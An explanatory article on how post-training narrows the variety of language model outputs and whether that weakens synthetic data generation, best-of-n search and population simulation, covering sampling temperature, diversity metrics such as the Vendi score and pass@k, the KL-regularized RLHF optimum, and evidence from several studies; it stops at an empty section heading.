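# Does the loss of output diversity in aligned models undermine synthetic data and search?

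## How models are sampled, what post-training does, and how variety is measured

Diversity loss is the fall in variety among a language model's answers to the same prompt after developers train the model to act as an assistant. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* repeats a common example, that ChatGPT seems unable to come up with more than a handful of jokes. A user who wants one good answer may never notice. The loss matters more to people who draw many answers and then keep them all or search among them, whether to write training data for another model, find a program that works, collect research ideas, or find inputs that make a model misbehave. Researchers disagree about how much it harms these uses. Some think it severely weakens these methods, some think post-training mostly removes bad answers, and some think the variety is still in the model and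 users can bring it out without retraining.

### From probabilities to samples

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, picture as one path through a branching tree:

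P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model defines a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible answers, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. Training can change that distribution a great deal without changing the most likely answer, and the change is then visible only across many samples.

Users can reshape the distribution too, with a setting called temperature. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, two tokens' probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 0.5, and about 0.63 and 0.37 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so every sample is the same. Another common setting, top-p sampling, removes unlikely tokens before the program samples.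 With p = 0.9, the program keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied but also introduces more errors, so the best setting depends on how many samples one can draw. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single attempt at each program, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and only one needed to work. Temperature also affects comparisons between models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled every model at 0.6 to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. If anything, this makes the base model look less varied than it is in normal use.

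### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This training does not make it answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues through the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The continuation is plausible as web text, and it shows that the variety in a base model's output includes both useful range and drift away from the topic.

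Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that, and it usually has three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, which Lambert says teaches format and the beginnings of instruction-following. Preference tuning then trains on comparisons between answers. Lambert says this mostly affects style and qualities that are hard to quantify. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A KL penalty limits how far the language model moves from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and learns directly from the pairs of answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces human judgement with a program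 that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

The proportions vary by developer. Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages of Olmo 3 Think, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked reasoning examples written by two other models, DPO used roughly 200,000 pairs, and the final stage used about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

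People in this debate tend to call all post-training "alignment", though much of it does not teach values. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, present RLVR as a way to build reasoning ability in domains where a program can check the result, and a reward for a correct sum carries no information about honesty or harm. Yet Yang and colleagues count as "aligned" even reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's, which are trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. The abstract of *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* lists GRPO, an algorithm best known for its use in RLVR, among preference-tuning methods. A finding that "alignment reduces diversity" may therefore rest on a chatbot tuned to please raters, or on a mathematics model whose last stage of training involved no human preference at all. It is safest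 to read "aligned model" as "post-trained model" and to ask in each case which stage reduced diversity.

### What many samples are for

Developers generate synthetic data by prompting a model many times, then train another model on the output. The data needs to cover its domain, because ten thousand arithmetic problems about sharing apples will teach a model less than ten thousand that range across arithmetic. When training takes several rounds, with each model learning from text that an earlier one wrote, that coverage has to last through every round. Red-teaming, in which a model writes prompts meant to provoke another model into harmful behaviour, also requires coverage, because testers want to find the many different ways a system can fail.

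In best-of-n sampling, the user draws n answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. If the scorer is a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer is acceptable, one correct answer is enough, however bad the others are. Where quality is a matter of degree, as with a summary, the user needs one excellent answer, so the top end of the distribution matters more than its breadth. Tree search scores partial answers and extends the promising ones. The goal is still usually one correct answer, but the search only helps if the model proposes different next steps at each fork. When a model generates research ideas, a person picks from a long list and wants a few excellent ones that do not repeat one another.

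Majority voting draws several answers and returns the most common one. It needs independent votes, and the correct answers should agree while the mistakes scatter. The goal is therefore variety in the ways of reaching an answer rather than in the final answers themselves. Karouzos and colleagues point out that sixteen near-identical answers carry no independent signal.

A model whose outputs vary little but are nearly always right could work very well for verifier-based search and still be a poor source of training data. There is no reason to expect diversity loss to affect all of these uses in the same way.

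### Measuring variety on four answers

Any measure of variety depends on what counts as different. Suppose a user asks four times for something to do on a rainy Saturday, and the model returns "Visit a museum", "Go and see a museum", "Spend the day at a museum" and "Take a cooking class". These are four distinct answers if we compare the strings, but only two if we compare their meanings.

Different answers are easy to count when questions have short, checkable answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses diff@k, the number of different final answers among k samples. But a plain count doesn't reflect proportions, so 99 museums and one cooking class count as two, just as an even split would.

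Entropy takes the proportions into account. If the groups of answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when every answer falls in one group and highest when the groups are equal. For shares of 3/4 and 1/4, it is 0.56 (with natural logarithms). The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. Here e^0.56 is about 1.75, so the set is as unpredictable as a fair choice among 1.75 options. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to tokens with their "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step.

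Most free text isn't already sorted into groups, so researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The mean embedding distance is the average distance over all pairs of answers. If we treat the three museum answers as identical and the cooking class as wholly unrelated to them, three of the six pairs have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the mean is 0.5.

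The Vendi score uses the same similarities but returns an effective number of different answers. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts it from ecology, where it gives an effective number of species. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the n × n table of similarities between all n answers, divided by n. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise how many independent directions the table contains. The score is 1 if all answers are identical and n if no two are at all similar. In the example, the non-zero eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, so the score is again 1.75. Its advantage over plain entropy is that nobody has to sort the answers into separate meanings. If the embeddings gave museums and cooking classes a similarity of one half, the score would drop to about 1.58.

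| Four answers to the prompt | Distinct wordings | Distinct meanings | Entropy of meanings | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four museums, worded differently | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three museums, one cooking class | 4 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Four unrelated activities | 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 1 | 4 |

Mean distance is the more popular of the two embedding measures and probably the worse one, because it levels off as variety grows. If a hundred answers are spread evenly over twenty unrelated activities instead of ten, mean distance rises only from 0.91 to 0.96, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or the distance between them. Several measures, including the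 Vendi score, beat mean distance on all three, and the researchers advise against using mean distance. They also found that results depend on the choice of embedding model. Most of this debate concerns only a handful of samples per prompt, so the ranking may not carry over exactly, but small differences in mean distance deserve little weight.

The pattern in the first row of the table occurs in practice. Karouzos and colleagues measured it in story writing, scoring wording by distinct word sequences (adjusted for length) and meaning by mean embedding distance. The wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the finished Olmo 3 Think, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would have shown a large gain in diversity.

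Then there is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the museums are closed, so that only the cooking class will do, and p = 0.25, a single sample succeeds 25% of the time, at least one of four succeeds 68% of the time, and at least one of sixteen succeeds 99% of the time. In practice p is unknown, and Chen and colleagues warn that putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct sample: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct answer in four samples and k = 2, this gives 0.50, whereas putting the estimate p = 0.25 into the formula gives 0.44.

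Researchers often use pass@k as a stand-in for diversity because it can distinguish between models with the same single-sample accuracy. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, while another always gets the first right and the second wrong. Both average 50% with one sample. With ten samples, the first model averages 99.9%, but the second stays at 50% because it puts all its probability on a wrong answer to the second question. However, pass@k also depends on accuracy, so a model that gives the same correct answer every time gets a perfect score despite having no variety.

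### Three kinds of narrowing

Variety among answers to one prompt is different from variety across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They took 500 Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries of each. To measure variety within a prompt, they scored the 16 summaries of each post together and averaged the scores over posts. To measure variety across prompts, they took one summary from each post and scored those together. The RLHF model was far less varied than the SFT model within prompts, in both wording and embedding distance, but only slightly less varied across prompts. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference between the models. Their first tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short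 texts. Because the baseline was the SFT model rather than the base model, the comparison doesn't capture any variety lost during SFT.

Someone who builds a training set can change the prompt for every item, so the variety of the finished set is what matters. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, score such a set against a reference collection on two axes. Fidelity measures how close each synthetic item is to its nearest reference item, and diversity measures how evenly the items spread over the reference collection. One excellent problem copied a thousand times would score well on fidelity and badly on diversity.

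Model collapse, unlike diversity loss, is the decline of models trained over several rounds on model-generated data, in which rare kinds of text progressively disappear. It can happen without any preference tuning, whereas diversity loss appears after one course of post-training, even if every example in it came from a person. The terms are easy to confuse. *Generative AI mode collapse* uses "mode collapse" to mean the loss of variety after RLHF or instruction tuning, which is diversity loss. The study of fine-tuning with "Model Collapse" in its title also exists, with a nearly identical abstract, as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. That study measures how each stage of post-training affects a model's variety, so its results are evidence about diversity loss and not direct evidence about what happens when models train on one another's text.

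## The case that lost variety undermines these methods

Extra samples help only if they differ from the ones already drawn, and post-training makes a model's samples more alike. Drawing more samples from a post-trained model therefore mostly produces repeats, which makes methods that depend on many samples much less useful. The logic of this pessimistic argument is hard to fault, but it leaves open how alike the samples become and whether the missing answers were worth having.

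The writer Gwern Branwen puts the view most bluntly in *Generative AI mode collapse*, which argues that preference tuning makes the temperature setting useless because the distribution of answers is the same at every temperature. Users can't raise the temperature to get many different attempts, so best-of-n sampling becomes less effective at finding correct answers. Tuned models also lose the ability to simulate varied populations, which undermines experiments that use them in place of human subjects. Gwern thinks companies accept this because post-training improves the default answer, which every user sees, while the loss shows only across many outputs. The narrowing also spreads to models that never went through RLHF, because many developers train on text from ChatGPT and their models pick up its habits.

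Arithmetic partly supports the claim about temperature. In the earlier example of two tokens at 75% and 25%, a temperature of 2 raised the rarer token to 37%. If post-training has moved the two to 99.9% and 0.1%, the same temperature raises the rarer token only to 3%. Temperature still has some effect, but restoring the old variety would require a temperature so high that thousands of nonsensical tokens would also gain probability.

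*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to an even spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and their deviation from an even spread was roughly ten times as large or more. Meta's own Instruct version answered 7 most of the time. West and Potts conclude that alignment techniques "should not be universally applied".

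Seven was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin. Post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, and the mathematics of reward maximization suggests how that could happen.

### How reward maximization sharpens a model

In RLHF, developers maximize the average reward r minus a KL penalty of strength b. With π for the model in training and ref for the reference model, the objective for a given prompt is

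Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y))

The sums run over all possible answers y. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Collecting the terms turns the objective into

b log Z − b KL(π, π\*), where π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π\*. Perfect training would therefore multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/b) and rescale.

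If two answers earn the same reward, RLHF doesn't change how often the model gives one relative to the other. So RLHF can narrow a model's choice among equally good answers only if the reward favours some of them over others.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, think that the raters are responsible. Their paper, which also proposes a prompting method for recovering variety, starts from the hypothesis that people favour familiar and predictable text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and of higher quality. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's own log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as true quality plus a bias of weight a:

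r(y) = r_true(y) + a log ref(y)

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ ref(y)^g · exp(r_true(y)/b), with g = 1 + a/b

Among answers of equal true quality, the exponential factor cancels and each answer's share is proportional to ref(y)^g. Any positive a makes g greater than one, which makes common answers even more common relative to uncommon ones. The effect is the same as sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of 1/g.

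Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, g is 6, and tuning changes the shares to about 95%, 4% and 0.4%. If only the third answer turns out to solve the user's problem, ten samples from the base model have an 89% chance of including it, while ten from the tuned model have a 4% chance. The user would need about 570 samples from the tuned model for the same 89% chance.

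In principle the user could undo the sharpening by sampling whole answers at a temperature of g, here 6, which restores the 50–30–20 split. But this also weakens the factor that separates good answers from bad ones, from exp(r_true/b) to exp(r_true/(a + b)). Where the reward had cut the odds of an answer one unit worse by a factor of about 22,000, it now cuts them by a factor of only about 5. So a high temperature brings back the bad answers along with the good ones. (The real setting works token by token, so it only approximates this.)

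Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of a using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. This is good evidence that raters' scores rise with typicality, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear, well-organized answer may be both more predictable and more helpful.

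Both estimates are close to the 0.5 in the example, but the example's numbers are only illustrative because the units differ. The fit used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 on the per-token scale is 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale, which gives a g of only about 1.06 with b = 0.1. The effect could still be considerable, because long answers differ widely in total probability. If one 100-token answer averages 0.3 more in log-probability per token than another, the bias multiplies its odds by about 5.5, in addition to the advantage it already had. The right value of b also depends on the scale of the reward. The derivation supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports any particular size.

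### A target with a single peak

One might hope that the narrowing comes from imperfect training, and that better algorithms or more computing power would cure it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it often wouldn't, because under common settings the optimum itself has a single peak. Their argument rests on the ratio between any two answers at the optimum:

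π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/b)

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, but their rewards differ by 0.1. If b is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the better-scoring answer becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. A learned reward model will almost never give two good poems exactly the same score, so even a trivial difference can determine which one the trained model writes.

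*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The exponential is never zero, so every answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. This is mathematically true, but no user will ever sample an answer whose probability is 10^−43.

RLVR is different because every correct answer usually earns 1 and every incorrect answer 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their probabilities keep the same ratios as in the reference model, whatever the value of b. If one correct proof is fifteen times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also fifteen times as likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. That is a demanding standard, and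 one could just as well say that the optimum fully preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers but adds none.

When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, adjusting the penalty weight b mostly changes which group of answers dominates, rather than gradually shifting the balance between them. In one of the paper's simulations, a common group of answers earns a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group earns 1.0, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. The two groups become equally likely when b is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value the common answers are more likely, and below it the higher-reward answers are. A strong penalty also leaves more probability on poor answers.

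Some researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction in which the penalty measures distance. The usual form, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own answers. Textbooks describe it as "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak of a target and ignores the others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this description fits models too simple to match the target, and that a flexible enough model can match every peak if the target has more than one. Switching to forward KL, the opposite direction, doesn't help when rewards are equal, because it still never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

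They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of values of b, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the theory predicts less narrowing. With equal rewards, the optimum should keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the base model hardly ever wrote 2, training must have narrowed the model beyond the optimum.

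Two other papers suggest why training might overshoot. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty only as an opposing force. Without the penalty, a model that always answers 1 earns as much reward as one that mixes 1s and 2s, so the reward doesn't correct a chance drift towards 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a weak penalty might add to the collapse. If the model can't match the ideal target exactly, training can only approximate it. When b is small enough, any advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs all differences in closeness to the base model, so a model that repeats one safe answer can score higher than a more varied one that makes slightly more mistakes. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

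### How much narrower post-trained models are

In an early study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Kirk and colleagues measured a sharp drop in variety among RLHF summaries of the same Reddit post. Later studies have looked at variety in individual tokens, whole answers and simulated populations.

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor (the number of plausible next tokens) for models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They drew 50 samples per prompt on tasks such as exam questions, news writing and stories. Post-training cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and as much as tenfold at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. These differences multiply as an answer grows. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to about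 6 equally likely continuations, and a branching factor of 2.4 to more than 6,000.

The output of base models also becomes less varied as they write, because each new token depends on more of the model's own text. Yang and colleagues saw this decline even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the start of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and post-trained models. Post-training lowers the branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

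They then tested how much sampling settings matter on science and mathematics questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. The table shows accuracy under strict settings and under looser ones that allow more low-probability tokens.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1, p = 1 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
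| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

Changing the settings makes little difference to the larger Instruct model, much as Gwern describes. The smaller one still loses a fifth of its accuracy, so "useless" is too strong as a general description of temperature. The table also counts against the pessimists' case because much of the variety the base models gained from looser settings on these questions consisted of wrong answers.

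Whole answers show a similar pattern, though its strength varies widely between models. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 groups per question, and the instruct version averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruct model. Because the grouping depends on wording, many of the base model's groups may be paraphrases. Severe loss is also not inevitable, since all ten answers fell into one group on only 5.5% of questions for a post-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.0% for Mistral-7B.

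Liu's main concern is a practical problem that Gwern doesn't mention. Some methods estimate how sure a model is by checking whether its samples agree. If a model gives the same answer ten times whether it is right or wrong, agreement doesn't help tell which it is. On the affected questions, these methods did no better than chance. Higher temperatures helped only partly. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

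A user could also try rewording the prompt. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested this on 15 tasks such as rolling a die or picking a random prime number. They used 100 lead-ins, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to formal ones, and collected 2,000 answers for each. In base models, the distribution of answers varied greatly with the lead-in. After post-training (already at the SFT stage), nearly all the lead-ins produced the same distribution, which closely matched one that a single lead-in had produced in the base model. Later training mostly added probability to the same peaks. Random numbers from 1 to 500 were an exception, perhaps because the range is too large for the method. For tasks like these, rewording the prompt therefore adds much less variety after post-training.

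Every model came closer to an even spread when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once instead of one at a time, and three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter models came closer than the base model did. The sequences still weren't random, because the post-trained models most often produced no repeats, while a truly random sequence of this kind most often contains three. But having no repeats is useful to someone who wants ten different suggestions.

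*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tests Gwern's claim about simulated populations more carefully. Varied answers can come from a population of people who disagree, or from many copies of one person who is unsure. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each of 150 simulated people twice which colour they associate with each of 199 words. If two answers from one person differ as much as answers from two different people, the population is effectively one person repeated. The paper's score rises as the differences between people grow relative to the differences within each person.

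Real people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, measured mostly against models that had already gone through SFT. In a second task, on which animals or politicians resemble one another, it lowered the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of a word by about 8 percentage points. One pair of models, based on Google's Gemma, didn't follow the pattern when the researchers varied the temperature. Raising the temperature increased the score less than adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt did, and it often produced invalid answers. Preference tuning therefore seems to reduce variety in simulated populations, but it explains only a small part of the gap between them and real people, and models without it are also poor substitutes for human subjects.

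### Whether the lost answers were useful

None of these measurements shows that the lost answers were any good. West and Potts come closest, because they chose tasks where unpredictability is valuable in itself.

In one experiment, models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and counter the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost by 15 percentage points, measured as the share of rounds lost minus the share won, and the post-trained versions lost by 21 to 50 points. In a hide-and-seek game, where a perfectly random player would win by 71 points, the base model won by 51, while the post-trained versions ranged from winning by 6 to losing by 38. The loss of variety clearly did harm here, although few real opponents can see a model's probabilities, and a model with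 access to a random number generator could use that instead.

Poetry is closer to what people want from many samples. West and Potts collected five poems on each of four topics from each of three models: the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and never the most pleasant. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, but its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08), as one would expect if raters lean towards typical poems. The base model might well suit an editor looking for one surprising poem, but probably not someone who had to use every poem. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only four topics.

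Most of the workflows at issue require more than originality. A program has to pass its tests, a training example has to be accurate, and a research idea has to be worth pursuing. In the example with three answers, the tuned model did badly because the user needed the rarest answer. If the user had needed the most common one, tuning would have raised the chance of success with a single sample from 50% to 95%. To show that post-training severely weakens these methods, the pessimists need evidence about effective diversity, which is variety counted only among answers good enough to use. A base model would have to yield more distinct, usable answers than its post-trained version from the same number of samples.

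## The case that post-training mostly removes bad answers

A program that prints random characters would score higher than any language model on many measures of variety, but its output would be useless as stories or training data. If much of a base model's variety consists of broken programs and off-topic answers, users lose nothing when post-training removes it. Alexander Shypula and colleagues take this view in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. The post-trained models they tested mostly had higher effective diversity than the base models.

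### Counting distinct, usable answers

Their measure takes K answers to a prompt, discards those that fail a quality test, and counts the different meanings that remain:

effective diversity = (number of distinct valid answers) / K

Suppose a model writes four programs. One crashes, two compute the same thing, and the fourth computes something else. That makes two distinct valid programs out of four, or 0.5.

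This score falls as K grows, because later answers increasingly repeat earlier ones. It would therefore be unfair to use it on valid answers alone, since a model with 10 valid programs has had fewer chances to repeat itself than a model with 28. For that comparison Shypula and colleagues use the share of pairs that differ:

pairwise diversity = (number of pairs with different meanings) / (K(K − 1)/2)

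The three valid programs in the example form three pairs, and the programs differ in two of them, so the score is 0.67. With more samples, the score approaches the probability that two random answers differ. The paper's general definition also counts a pair as different when only one of the two programs is valid, which would reward a model for occasionally writing programs that crash. The appendix on writing requires both answers to be valid. The two definitions agree when every program in the set is valid.

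The researchers turned 108 competition problems into open-ended programming tasks. Each prompt described an input, such as up to 30 sets of four real numbers, and asked for a function that accepts it, leaving the model to decide what the function should compute. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test input.

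They drew 32 programs per task from each of 19 models, under three prompts. The models were the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, Meta's chat versions, and Tulu, a series of post-trained versions of the same base models that includes separate SFT, DPO and RL models. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large, and positive values mean that the second kind of model scored higher.

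| Comparison | Share of programs that were valid | Effective diversity | Pairwise diversity among valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 1.37 | 1.36 | – |
| Base to DPO | 1.11 | 1.10 | – |
| Base to RL | 1.67 | 1.54 | – |
| SFT to DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.71 |
| SFT to RL | 3.19 | 2.49 | −3.12 |

Every kind of post-training increased effective diversity over the base model. Embedding distance gave the opposite ranking, with base models well ahead (d = −1.53 for post-trained models as a group). RL made valid programs much more alike than SFT did, but it produced so many more of them that the number of distinct ones still rose. That result rests on three Tulu models under three prompts. The differences between SFT and DPO were not statistically significant. The paper gives no valid-only comparison for base models, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT removed from the programs that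 worked. (Karouzos and colleagues separated removed errors from narrowing in Olmo 3.)

According to the abstract, preference tuning reduces variety in form while preserving variety in content. This is true of effective diversity across all samples, but not among valid programs alone. There, preference-tuned models were much more repetitive than SFT models in what their programs computed (d = −1.31), while the differences in wording and syntax were small and not significant. The larger number of working programs made up for this loss of variety in content.

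A pessimist could fairly object that "valid" is a very low standard. Functions that square their input or add one to it are valid, but nobody would want a training set full of them. The main results held in a stricter test that accepted only programs returning lists of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers. But that test mostly measures whether a model can follow a format, which post-training teaches directly. Some of the base models' failures may have been good ideas in the wrong format.

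### When a model judges quality

Writing can be held to a more demanding standard, but a person or model has to judge whether it meets that standard. Shypula and colleagues used 30 prompts, ten each for stories, argumentative essays and brainstorming, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers for quality and pairs of answers for similarity. In one version of their measure, answers counted only if they scored above half marks for quality, and pairs only if they scored above half marks for difference. Post-trained models scored higher than base models on all three tasks (d = 1.67, 1.69 and 0.86). Preference-tuned models had a smaller advantage over SFT models for stories and essays (d = 0.58 and 0.41) and none for brainstorming.

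A second version multiplies the difference between two answers by the quality score of each, so quality counts twice. With no examples in the prompt, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B scored about 60 out of 100 for variety and 59 for quality, while the RL version scored 25 and 91. Their effective diversity was almost the same, at 19.8 and 19.0. Whether the two models are equally useful depends on how much the user values better stories relative to more varied ones.

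The gain over base models was also far from universal in the raw scores. Meta's own chat models had lower effective diversity than their base models in ten of twelve comparisons, so the average gain came mainly from Tulu. The prompts may partly explain Meta's results. When the prompts included examples, the judge tended to rate the writing of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models below that of the base models, which lost variety doesn't easily explain.

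GPT-4.1-mini is itself post-trained, so it may have the biases that post-training introduces. If it favours typical text, as human raters seem to, it will give lower scores to the unusual answers that base models are more likely to produce, making the finding partly circular. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that a model's scores are harder to interpret than the result of running code and may be open to gaming. The programming study avoids this problem, but its standard reveals little about whether a program is worth having.

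### Several answers folded into one

Post-training might also reduce variety between answers by making each answer more comprehensive. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, drawing five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, the chat version's answers averaged 412 words against the base model's 37, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5 against 2.21. The chat version's answers to the same question also shared more of their words (0.36 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), though some of that overlap may come from their length, since longer texts tend to share more common words.

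The researchers then looked for useful content that the chat version had dropped. For each open-ended request, GPT-4 rated how helpful the base model's answers were and how fully a chat answer covered their content. Base answers with a lot of content that the chat answer lacked were mostly unhelpful, and the chat answer usually covered the helpful ones. On the controversial questions, the base model's answers usually argued for yes or no, while the chat version's usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

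This helps someone who asks once much more than someone who needs many samples. Five similar surveys of a debate are little more useful as training data than one, and best-of-n sampling gains little when the samples are alike. A model can list five arguments in one answer, but it can't merge five plots into one story and keep them all. The test also rated each base answer as a whole, so a rambling answer with one original suggestion could count as unhelpful.

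### Which differences matter

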